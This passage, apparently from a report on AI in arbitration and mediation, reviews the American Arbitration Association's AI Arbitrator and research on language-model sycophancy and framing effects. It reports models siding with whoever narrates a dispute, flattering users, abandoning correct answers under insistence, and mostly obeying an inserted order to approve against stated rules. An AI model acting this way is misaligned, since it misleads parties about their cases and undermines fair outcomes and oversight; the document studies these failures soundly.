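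Predicting outcomes from real filings would be harder. The models worked from summaries of the published decisions, without the rulings. A judge who has already decided will tend to tell the facts in a way that fits the result, and removing the ruling doesn't correct that slant. Pawar and colleagues also dropped the insurance cases with no clear winner. Today's models are far stronger and would surely score higher, but a new test would need the parties' original filings to avoid the slant in judges' accounts.

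A system can look fairly accurate while being almost useless to one side. In the web address cases, Mistral named the complainant as the stronger party in all but two of the 351 disputes, and it still scored 67% because complainants usually won. Llama did better, but its most balanced version recognised only 31% of the cases that the respondent had won.

In one insurance case, the summary wrongly gave the insurer the customer's argument that the driver had a valid licence. The model rated it as a weak argument for the insurer, and the error contributed to the wrong side winning. This is a good reason for the AI Arbitrator's early check, because an insurer would immediately notice the customer's argument listed as its own.

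Rating the arguments first generally made the models better at picking winners but worse at explaining their choices. Their explanations were often just a formulaic statement that one side's arguments were stronger than the other's, which is of little use to a reviewer even when the answer is right.

### Does the arbitrator still decide?

The American Arbitration Association describes the AI as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool". But Bridget McCormack, its president at the time, said yes when asked on the Association's podcast whether parties were choosing to have a dispute "essentially resolved by AI". She then stressed that people supervise the process throughout.

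The promised savings give arbitrators a reason not to read the whole file. If the roofing file takes six hours to read and the award four hours to write, an arbitrator who reads everything before opening the draft saves some of the four hours, but has to read less to save much more. In the same podcast, Rossi said the Association wanted to reduce "human touch points" as much as possible, because that is where the efficiency comes from, while keeping staff available to help.

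The draft also supplies a figure and a line of reasoning before the arbitrator has formed a view. The arbitrator can check every citation and still miss a photograph that the draft never mentions. *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay that the Association published in May 2026, rejects the fear of rubber-stamping as cynical. It predicts that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That seems plausible for the first 20 awards, but reviewing drafts will be routine by the five-hundredth, so the early awards would be a poor guide to the later ones.

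A Canadian case shows how badly a human signature can fail as a safeguard. Gowling WLG's *Quebec Court Weighs In on AI Use in Arbitration* describes an August 2025 award in which a Quebec arbitrator dismissed a claim, citing three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist. The province's Superior Court overturned the award in April 2026, finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*. The case did not involve the Association's system, which has more checks. The court could detect the problem only because the sources were fake. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when nothing in the award is invented.

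American parties may find it harder to get such an award overturned. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused one of the Association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

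The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The Association should publish how often reviewers overturn the AI, but that rate would be easy to misread because it doesn't show how many errors they missed. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 awards, 100 of them wrong, and the arbitrators correct 60. They have changed 6% of the drafts and signed 40 bad awards. If only 60 drafts are wrong and the arbitrators correct them all, they have still changed 6% but signed no bad awards.

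Telling these apart requires an experiment with real arbitrators, and the evidence so far doesn't include one. Pawar and colleagues planned a study with human decision-makers, but their published tests only compared models with past rulings. The Association is well placed to run the experiment because it has closed cases and, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, more than 1,100 arbitrators and mediators on its construction panel. It could give the same closed files to three groups of arbitrators. One group would get no draft, one a sound draft, and one a draft with a planted mistake, such as the miscounted ten days. If the third group made that mistake much more often than the first, the review would not be independent.

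Until someone has done this, a simple precaution would be to have arbitrators write down a provisional result before they open the draft. They would have to read the file first, so the draft would save less time.

### When one side is a repeat user

The roofer and the contractor are both businesses, and either can insist on an ordinary arbitration. Bloomberg Government reported that the Association expects the tool to move eventually into consumer and employment cases. The Association's consumer rules already suit the tool's documents-only format. Since 2025, consumer cases worth $25,000 or less are decided on documents alone unless the arbitrator finds a hearing necessary, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association Announces New Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025). Before that, either side could ask for a hearing and get one. The Association received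 9,419 single consumer disputes in 2025, so the consumer market is much larger than the construction one, where it decides a few hundred cases a year on documents.

Consent to the AI Arbitrator would mean less in consumer disputes. Agreeing in advance is reasonable for companies whose lawyers read the contract, but under the same rule a laptop buyer could opt in just by accepting a shop's terms of sale. Buyers would have a real choice if they were asked again once the dispute had started and offered ordinary arbitration at the same price.

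The check on the summaries would also weaken, because people without a lawyer would struggle to spot omissions, as they do in Singapore's tribunals. A buyer who has never brought a claim may approve a summary because it looks official, and the arbitrator then receives a version of the case that the buyer appears to have confirmed. Some buyers would still be better off than they are now, because few people would hire a lawyer over $400 and the software would organize their evidence into a claim.

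A company with 300 similar disputes a year can learn which wording works. If a consumer version of the Resolution Simulator appeared, the company could also test its standard defence on the same software that later drafts the award, and rewrite the defence until the simulated decision came out in its favour. The buyer files only once, so has nothing to compare the result with. The Association could limit the number of simulations, or give the buyer free use of the simulator with the company's defence already loaded.

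The largest risk may be that one system repeats the same mistake. Human arbitrators misread contracts in different ways, so their errors partly cancel out across 300 cases. A system that misreads a shop's returns clause may misread it in all 300. If the error costs each buyer $50, the shop gains $15,000 and no buyer has enough at stake to fight it. Each arbitrator who sees only one file will probably find the draft's reading plausible. Only someone who compared the awards across the shop's cases would notice the error, and the Association is the only body that holds them all.

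## How the telling of a dispute changes the model's answer

Language models often judge the same facts differently when they are worded differently, a tendency called framing susceptibility. A company can gain by rewriting its standard defence only if the software has this tendency. Four influences matter in a dispute, and each needs its own test because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

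| Influence | In the laptop dispute |
|---|---|
| Who narrates | The buyer writes "I received an old machine", or the seller writes "I sent what I advertised" |
| Emotional wording | The buyer adds that the laptop was a present for a sick daughter |
| The label on a speaker | The same sentence comes from "me", "Speaker 2" or "an AI" |
| Order and first number | The model reads the seller's account first, or sees a demand for $900 before any evidence |

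Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the person it is talking to, partly explains this. It can't explain all of it, because labels also change how a model judges a conversation between strangers.

### One dispute, told twice

The basic test is to write up one dispute twice, once from the buyer's side and once from the seller's, and ask the model in separate conversations whether the narrator is in the wrong. If the model blames the seller in one conversation, it should also blame the seller in the other. Researchers can spot a contradiction without knowing who is right, which makes the test useful for disputes that have no official answer.

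Suppose a researcher runs the test on 100 disputes in which neutral readers all side with the buyer.

| Answer to the buyer | Answer to the seller | Disputes | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| You're in the right | You're in the right | 40 | Backed whoever was asking |
| You're in the right | You're in the wrong | 45 | Backed the buyer both times |
| You're in the wrong | You're in the right | 10 | Backed the seller both times |
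| You're in the wrong | You're in the wrong | 5 | Blamed whoever was asking |

The model agreed with the neutral readers in 85 disputes when the buyers asked and in 50 when the sellers asked. A test that uses only one side's stories can therefore miss the problem, since the model would have looked fairly reliable if only the buyers had asked.

Some of the 40 could be chance. A model that answered at random would tell both sides they were right in about 25 disputes and tell both they were wrong in about another 25. The evidence of favoritism is the gap between the 40 disputes in which the model told both sides they were right and the 5 in which it told both they were wrong. The disputes also need a clear wrongdoer, since "you're in the right" can be an honest answer to both people when nobody did anything wrong.

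### Both sides of 1,591 quarrels

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ELEPHANT* whether a model's verdict on a quarrel depends on who describes it. They used posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each one from the wrongdoer's side. Eleven models then gave one-word verdicts between March and September 2025. On average, the models judged the narrator not at fault in both versions of 48% of the quarrels.

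Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each cleared both sides in 15% of the pairs, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama-3-8B in 68%. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones in the same family.

One-word verdicts probably understate how much the telling affects the reply a person in a dispute would see. When the models could reply freely, they accepted both narrators' framing of events in 76% of the pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although its one-word verdicts had cleared both sides in only 22%. A buyer and a seller could therefore each get a reply that accepts their own description of events, even if the same model would blame the seller when forced to choose.

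Wang checked the retold posts in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% had lost important details. If a retold post leaves out the worst thing the wrongdoer did, the model may be reasonable to clear that narrator based on what it was told. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points but still left a substantial effect. Real wrongdoers also leave out their worst conduct, so the uncorrected rate may be closer to what happens in practice, but it mixes the model's favoritism with the narrator's omissions.

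Newer models still have the problem. Klem and Peters ran the test on 1,000 of the pairs in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026). They used ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared each company's chat website with its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software.

DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 points higher on the website. Chance explains little of these differences, because three repeated runs on the websites gave the same result for 91.4% of the pairs. One possible cause is that the companies give their chat products extra instructions about warmth and tone, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. A court that tests a model through the API should not assume that parties who use the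 same model at home get the same answers.

The habit may come partly from the data developers use to train models on people's preferences. In three collections of advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the answers people preferred emotionally validated the user, compared with 33% of those they rejected. The difference is small, but training on many such choices repeatedly rewards validation.

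### Replacing one name with "Me"

ELEPHANT cannot isolate the effect of being the narrator, because two tellings of a quarrel differ in hundreds of words. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took real arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", leaving every message unchanged.

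Four small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1-mini) answered three questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that recognized the attack or named the attacker.

| Question | Usernames only | The attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a personal attack take place? | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Who made it? | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Whose behavior was more problematic? | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |

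The models noticed the attack about as often regardless of which speaker was labelled "Me", but they blamed the attacker less when the attacker had that label. The label had a larger effect when the evidence was weaker. When the models saw only the messages leading up to the attack, labelling the attacker "Me" reduced blame for the attacker from 48.2% to 38.3%.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. With the attack visible, the label cut blame by 19.6 points for Llama and 18.2 for Qwen, but by only 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini was also the most accurate of the four on the blame question, though it wrongly picked an innocent "Me" in 13.8% of its answers.

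When an innocent person was labelled "Me", the models did 13.1 points better at naming the attacker in arguments between two people, but no better in arguments among six. Farzi and colleagues suggest that the models were simply avoiding "Me", which in a two-person argument leaves only the other person to accuse. Most small claims have two sides, so a seller who pastes in a message thread with their own lines marked "Me" may shift blame onto the buyer without changing the wording of the messages.

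### When a claim has a speaker

Speaker labels can affect a model's answer even when none of the speakers is the user. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same claim in two ways. One prompt presented the claim on its own and asked whether it was correct, while the other attributed it to "Speaker 2" and asked whether Speaker 2 was correct.

Average accuracy can hide the effect. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 true statements and rejects 80 of 100 false ones. Once the statements have a speaker, it accepts 75 of the true ones and rejects 65 of the false ones. It is right 140 times out of 200 in both cases, but it has become much more agreeable. The dialogic deference score measures this shift:

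Dialogic deference score = change in accuracy on correct claims − change in accuracy on incorrect claims

Here the score is 15 − (−15) = 30. A positive score means the model agrees more when a claim has a speaker, and a negative score means it agrees less.

The researchers calculated the score for nine sets of test questions on subjects such as science, medicine and everyday advice. They also used 280 real conflicts from another Reddit forum, where people post their private messages and ask whether they are overreacting. For these conflicts, the claim was that the other person was or was not overreacting, and "Speaker 2" was the person who posted the messages.

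| Model | Nine sets of test questions | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.5 | +31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +23.1 | +86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +29.9 | +68.6 |

All four models agreed with speakers far more often in the real conflicts than on the ordinary questions. Gemma accepted correct claims 31 percentage points more often and rejected incorrect ones 55 points less often. GPT-4o would have seemed slightly sceptical of speakers if tested only on the ordinary questions.

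The right answers for the real conflicts are debatable. If the forum decided that the person posting was not overreacting, Rabbani and colleagues assumed that the other person was, although both may have been reasonable. This assumption hardly affects the score, which is the sum of the model's increased agreement with two opposite claims and stays the same whichever claim counts as correct. It does affect the accuracy figures for these conflicts.

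In a further test on factual questions, whether the speaker was labeled as a person or an AI mattered more than the speaker's name. GPT-4o-mini scored 28.0 when the claim came from "Speaker 2". Calling the speaker "LLM" lowered the score by 16.2 points, and calling the speaker "User" raised it by 1.5. Names that suggested a gender or an ethnic background changed it by about five points at most. A model might also give less credit to a statement marked as written with AI, though nobody has tested this in a dispute. If so, a party who disclosed a chatbot's help would do worse than one who used a chatbot without saying so.

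Insistence alone can also change a model's answer. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, told five small models that their previous answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. Accuracy fell substantially for every model. The share of true statements that Llama-3.1-8B recognized fell from 31.3% to 0.1%. An AI mediator with this weakness would favor whichever party kept objecting.

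### Sympathy, prestige and remorse

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested the virtuous-victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because something bad happened to them. In two versions of a story, a student lends a classmate an iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Five models from 2025 rated the lender's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad. In an earlier experiment with people, the increase was 0.5 points.

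The halo effect, in which one impressive trait affects unrelated judgments, was mostly weaker in the models than in people. For the same discrimination, models ordered a prestigious company to pay about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with three times in human cases. When an expert witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was changed by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 in people.

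Liu's study is small, with ten valid answers per condition, and some models refused to answer the more serious questions. In a story about an assault, ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the top score of 9 even in the version without the assault, so the assault could not raise her score. Rating someone's character also differs from deciding a dispute, since a model may rate a sympathetic buyer as more honest and still decide against that buyer.

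Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, looked at verdicts on a much larger scale. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, along with the defendants' statements and profiles of 12 jurors with different politics. Twenty models then played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, some after seeing the defendant's statement and some without it. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

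The statement left between 68% and 86% of the verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. Gemini 3 Flash became milder by 0.55 points, Qwen3 became harsher by 0.59, and GPT-5.5 barely changed. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others found an emotional speech suspicious. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a more consistent influence than emotion or remorse.

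This last result may not carry over to a neutral AI mediator, because Wu instructed each model to play a person with particular politics. The statements also combined emotion with arguments. A defendant who explains that she hid a weapon to protect her family has given the jury a possible defence, so a changed verdict may be correct. Wu did not compare the statements with neutral ones of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the emotion from that of the arguments.

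### Who goes first, and with what number?

There is much less evidence on the effects of opening figures and the order of the accounts. Farzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models comparing two answers tended to favor the one they read first, but those answers were to ordinary questions, not accounts of a dispute. Liu recounts that numbers from rigged dice influenced how heavy a sentence people imposed, and mentions a study that found a similar effect in language models.

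Anyone who tests this in a settlement tool will have to allow for random variation. In Liu's discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts, with no opening demand. Comparing one high-demand run with one low-demand run would therefore not show whether the demand made a difference. For the laptop dispute, a tester could run the same file 50 times with a demand of $400 and 50 times with a demand of $900, then repeat both sets with the seller's account first.

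### A hardship story and a credit score

The best evidence that models are not swayed by how a case is told comes from decisions under written rules. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and an applicant has 672. In one version of the file, the applicant describes losing a safe home. In another, an equally long passage describes a botanical garden. The model should refuse the loan both times. In a third version, the score is 700, and the model should approve the loan.

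In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) built nine cases about loans, grade appeals and hospital triage. They gave the cases to eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, and collected 16,564 valid answers. Emotional stories changed the rate of favorable decisions by −0.1 percentage points compared with neutral ones, with a 95% range from −1.7 to +1.4. The most emotional stories had no more effect than the mildest.

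Chun and Elkins compare this with people by using Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Framing had an effect size (h) of 0.003 on the models, equivalent to a rise in approvals from 50% to 50.15%. Experiments on framing in people typically find an h between 0.3 and 0.8, equivalent to a rise from 50% to between about 65% and 86%. The effect on the models was therefore at least 100 times smaller than is typical in people.

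The ratio is rough because the human figures come from other experiments with different tasks. The near-zero result for the models is much firmer. It held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore the story. When they placed the story among the facts of the case, favorable decisions rose by 2.3 points, but the uncertainty range included zero. A later set of immigration cases showed a detectable shift of 0.8 points, too small to matter much in practice.

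The models changed their decision in 82.2% of the checks where the decisive fact changed, so they were not just repeating the same answer. They passed close to 100% of the checks in the loan and triage cases. Most failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether a student had adequate documents, where the models passed only 44.1% and 55.3% of the checks. Their resistance to sympathy did not extend to direct orders. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models followed it.

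### Do stated rules protect the model?

These results suggest that framing affects a model's answer less when the model applies a stated rule than when it answers an open question about blame. Farzi and colleagues provide the best support, because they gave their models the same arguments with the same labels and changed only the question. Moving the "Me" label from the attacker to someone else changed the results by about one point when the question was whether an attack had taken place, and by 12 points when it was whose behavior was worse.

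But the way a question is presented can change a model's answer even when the question has a definite one. The same change of label moved the results by 6.5 points on the question of who made the attack. In DialDefer, GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science questions, which means it became much less willing to accept a claim when it was attributed to a speaker.

The studies differ in more than whether they supplied a rule. Chun and Elkins varied the emotion but kept the same narrator, whereas ELEPHANT varied the narrator and supplied no rule. Models may resist emotional language but still side with the narrator, with rules making little difference. A direct test would tell each of 100 disputes from both sides, with and without a stated rule, in plain and in emotional language. A researcher could run the resulting 800 prompts in a day. If rules keep models from siding with the narrator,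 the model should back both narrators in far fewer disputes whenever the prompt includes the rule.

Even a clear success would leave a practical difficulty, because a rule can protect a decision from framing only once somebody has settled the facts. The loan applicant's score is 672 no matter who describes the case. In the laptop dispute, the rule may be that a buyer gets a refund if the goods do not match the listing, but the buyer and seller disagree about whether they match. Framing can affect how that question is answered, and therefore the outcome, even if the model applies the rule perfectly.

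For now, it is reasonable to trust that a sympathetic account will not change a model's answer when the model is checking a deadline or a fixed threshold on undisputed facts. There is much less reason to trust this when the model is judging which parent has been more cooperative. Much of family law is closer to the second task, since standards such as a child's best interests leave a lot to judgment.

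### What this could mean for private sessions

None of these experiments tested a model in a mediation with private sessions, so applying their results here is an inference. In a private session, the model receives one person's first-person account with nobody present to object. Under these conditions, models in ELEPHANT often told each side that it was not at fault.

Suppose an AI mediator hears the laptop buyer alone and agrees that a full refund is fair. It then hears the seller alone and agrees that the listing was accurate and $50 would be generous. If both parties believe the mediator, it has created a $350 gap that it must now close. A human mediator could make the same mistake, but would probably notice that they had agreed with both sides in one afternoon. Software that runs each session as a separate conversation may have no record of the contradiction.

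A mediator can sympathize with both people, telling the buyer that the wait must have been frustrating and the seller that a bad review hurts, because these may both be true. But it is a problem if the model's assessment of the facts or of fair terms changes depending on which party it is answering. An operator could test for this before launch by playing both parties in invented disputes and comparing the model's answers to each about the likely outcome.

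Accepting the narrator's framing can also hurt the narrator. A parent who has lived with an abusive partner may say, "I always provoke him, so he should probably have the house." A model that accepts this description will wrongly agree with the parent. ELEPHANT's narrators were mostly defending themselves, so its results don't measure how often models would accept this kind of self-blame. Mediation providers would need to add such cases to their tests.

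### Remedies that researchers have tested

Rewriting a story in the third person takes little effort and seems promising, since it removes the first-person narrator whom the model might favor. Cheng and colleagues tested this on several models. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of quarrels in which the model cleared both sides, and the last row gives the percentage in which its free-form reply validated both.

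| Measure | Model | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | GPT-4o | 40 | 35 |
| One-word verdict | Llama-3.3-70B | 67 | 68 |
| Free reply | GPT-4o | 69 | 29 |

Rewriting the disputes in the third person made the replies far less flattering but barely changed the verdicts. One likely reason is that the third-person version still contains one person's choice of facts. For example, changing "I received an old laptop" to "The buyer received an old laptop" still gives only the buyer's side.

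Plain instructions have also had mixed results. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to every case or to none. In Rabbani and colleagues' experiments, telling Qwen to be honest cut its deference score on the nine sets of test questions from 33.8 to 10.4, but did not make its answers more accurate and made it too sceptical on three of the sets. Asking a question instead of making a statement may also help. In tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) on topics such as social relationships and mental health, statements drew substantially more sycophancy than questions.

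Further training works better when the new cases resemble the training data. Rabbani and colleagues trained Qwen to judge a claim the same way whether or not it was attributed to a speaker. Its accuracy on the test questions rose from 59.2% to 81.2%, and its deference score fell to 9.7. But on the real conflicts, the trained model agreed with everything. A mediation provider that trains a model on tidy examples should therefore test it on real disputes.

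Models that reason before they answer may be more consistent. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cleared both sides in 49% of the quarrels, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a judge.

Another approach makes the model consider the opposite wording before giving a final answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) had eight models answer a question, look at a reversed version of it, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their first answer. On a standard test of social stereotypes, this cut the difference in results between positively and negatively worded questions by 92% on average. A version for disputes could have the model restate the case as the other party would before it suggests terms. Nobody has shown that the gain would be as large there, and reconstructing a seller's side from the buyer's complaint is much harder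 than reversing a sentence about a stereotype.

Giving the model both accounts supplies missing facts that rewording one account cannot, but it does not fully solve the problem. The models in the Wikipedia experiment read everything both sides had written and still judged "Me" more leniently. A tool should therefore present both accounts together with neutral labels, such as "Party A" and "Party B", and remove "me" and "you" from pasted messages. Farzi and colleagues' results give some idea of the benefit. Blame for the attacker was 8.2 points higher when the speakers were identified by usernames than when the attacker was labelled "Me".

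Swapping roles uses the side-swapping test as a routine check. The software runs each dispute twice, exchanging the labels and the order of the accounts, and uses the answer only if it stays the same. If the two runs were the buyer's and the seller's tellings of each of the 100 invented disputes above, the check would pass 55 disputes and send 45 to a person. The model would agree with the neutral readers in 45 of the 55 (82%), compared with 67.5% of its answers to buyers and sellers together without the check.

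The other ten disputes would pass the check with the wrong answer because a model can make the same mistake in both runs, so a human reviewer still needs to sample the cases that pass. When the output is a sum of money, the software should show the reviewer both figures rather than their average. If one run suggests a refund of $380 and the other $120, the $250 average is a midpoint between two readings of the same file, but it could be mistaken for a compromise between the parties.

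## Parties who consult a chatbot about their own dispute

Neutral labels and role swaps help only if the software includes them. The laptop buyer can bypass them by opening ChatGPT on a phone during a break and typing a first-person account. AI then influences a mediation that has no official AI tool, and the mediator and the seller may never find out.

Before the session, the buyer might ask a chatbot what the claim is worth. Later, the buyer might paste in the seller's latest message and ask how to reply, or ask whether to accept $250. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* mentions AI coaches that prepare parties for mediation, but a general chatbot will answer the same questions.

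A wrong answer about the value of the claim can lead to a wrong decision about the offer. Suppose court would cost the buyer $60 in fees and time, and the true chance of winning the full $400 is 60%. Going to court is then worth $180 on average, so $250 is a good offer. If a chatbot given only the buyer's side puts the chance at 90%, court seems to be worth $300, so the buyer refuses the offer and just looks stubborn to the mediator. Refusing costs the buyer $70 on average.

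### What flattering replies do to people

Models often side with whoever tells the story, which matters mainly if the flattery influences people. In October 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues released a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that tested whether it does in two experiments with 1,604 people. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* the following March, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people.

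They first compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (50% in the preprint). This seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over everyday advice questions and Reddit posts. On everyday advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The models affirmed 51% of the Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be wrong, and 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

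The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts that the forum condemned. The everyday figure leaves out replies that took no clear position, so for a typical model it is based on only 885 of the 3,027 replies. Including the excluded replies in various ways changed the numbers, but the models still affirmed users much more often than people did.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

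Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
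| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is the closest to how a party would prepare for mediation, and it had the smallest effects. People probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. Still, a single conversation changed how right they felt by a full point and their willingness to make amends by half a point.

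Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person. After critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering ones. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which mediators spend much of a session trying to get each party to consider.

Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI, but it influenced their judgment about as much as one labelled as human. They also rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the same model again. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reported that participants found the flattering and critical models equally objective. A party may therefore agree when a mediator says "that's only a chatbot" without changing their mind about the dispute.

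### How much of this carries over to mediation

The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. They compared a flattering model with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explained that a neutral group would be hard to create because readers often took neutral replies as approval. A group that simply thought about the conflict for ten minutes would have helped.

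Feeling less certain of being right is not always an improvement either. In the live chats, the critical model condemned everyone's conduct, whether or not they had done anything wrong. A tenant whose landlord has wrongly kept her deposit should feel that she is in the right, and a chatbot that persuaded her to apologize would harm her.

The participants were all in the United States, and the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, such as leaving someone out, in which nobody stood to lose a house or time with a child. Participants rated their intentions straight after the conversation, so the ratings do not show whether anyone later apologized or settled. The effects could be weaker in mediation, where the other side and a mediator supply the missing perspective, or stronger, since a separating parent may consult a chatbot every evening for months. Dana Calacci, a researcher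 at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*) that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

Researchers could randomly assign parties in real mediations to prepare with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to present both sides, or a printed guide. They could then compare the first offers, the settlements, and how the parties felt about the settlements a few months later.

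### What mediators and lawyers report

Practitioners describe much the same problem. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports lawyers' complaints that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often. These complaints are plausible, but they come from people whose advice competes with the chatbot's. Second-guessing a lawyer can also be sensible, for example when the lawyer has missed a deadline or charges by the hour for a case that should settle.

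The mediator Julia Burns gives a more detailed account in *Where is AI Heading?*, published by the Civil Mediation Council, a professional body for mediators in England and Wales. Burns joined a mediation by video while the parties and their lawyers sat in separate rooms. She would make progress with one party on a point, such as the value of a property, but the point would come back later as though they had never discussed it. Near the end she realized that this party had been feeding parts of the discussion into an AI tool, mostly while she was in the other room, and using it to prepare his responses.

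The two sides were very close to a settlement when he walked out on what Burns considered a good offer. A few days later, he accepted the last offer the other side had made that day. Burns wondered whether the AI had recommended leaving as a tactic, but she does not report what it wrote, and people walked out of mediations before chatbots existed. Her account is stronger evidence that the tool disrupted the conversation than that it caused him to leave.

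Burns also mentions two clients who arrived with a prepared strategy, followed it move by move, and settled very close to the figure AI had predicted. The prediction may have been good, or the clients may have helped make it come true by sticking to the plan. The 12 predictions in Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (2025), described earlier, could not have influenced the outcomes because those disputes had already settled.

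Parties also use predictions as bargaining tools. A buyer who says "the AI gives me a 90% chance" presents the figure as a neutral opinion, although it may rest entirely on the buyer's account. The Civil Mediation Council's *CJC AI Consultation Response* (2026) therefore recommends that people declare when a prediction cited in mediation came from AI, and possibly which tool produced it. The seller would learn little from the tool's name. Seeing the buyer's prompt would help more, because the seller could then point out that it omits the listing.

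Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that some mediators sit down with a party whose position a chatbot has entrenched and run the scenario through the chatbot again. They change the facts slightly and also generate the other side's view, so the party can see the answer change without having to lose an argument with the mediator. Burns describes an American mediator, Susan Guthrie, who openly uses AI to generate options with divorcing couples. Guthrie says this calms them and helps them stop blaming each other and solve the problem together.

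Nobody can tell from these accounts how often parties use AI or how often it changes the result. Mediators notice when AI use disrupts a case, but not when a party quietly uses a chatbot to write a reasonable offer. The Civil Mediation Council surveyed mediators on AI until 17 July 2026. The results, once published, should give a broader picture than a few anecdotes, but they will still leave out any use that mediators didn't notice.

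### Cheap help for people without lawyers

Many people expect too little rather than too much. The tenant described earlier, who asks for only half her deposit, could quickly learn from a chatbot that she is owed all of it. She would then enter the mediation with a higher demand, and the landlord's lawyer might complain that AI had made her unrealistic.

Legal advice is also too expensive for most small disputes. Sellers (2026), in *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, reports that employment lawyers in the United States typically charge $300 to $500 an hour. At $300 an hour, the laptop buyer would spend the whole $400 on 80 minutes of advice.

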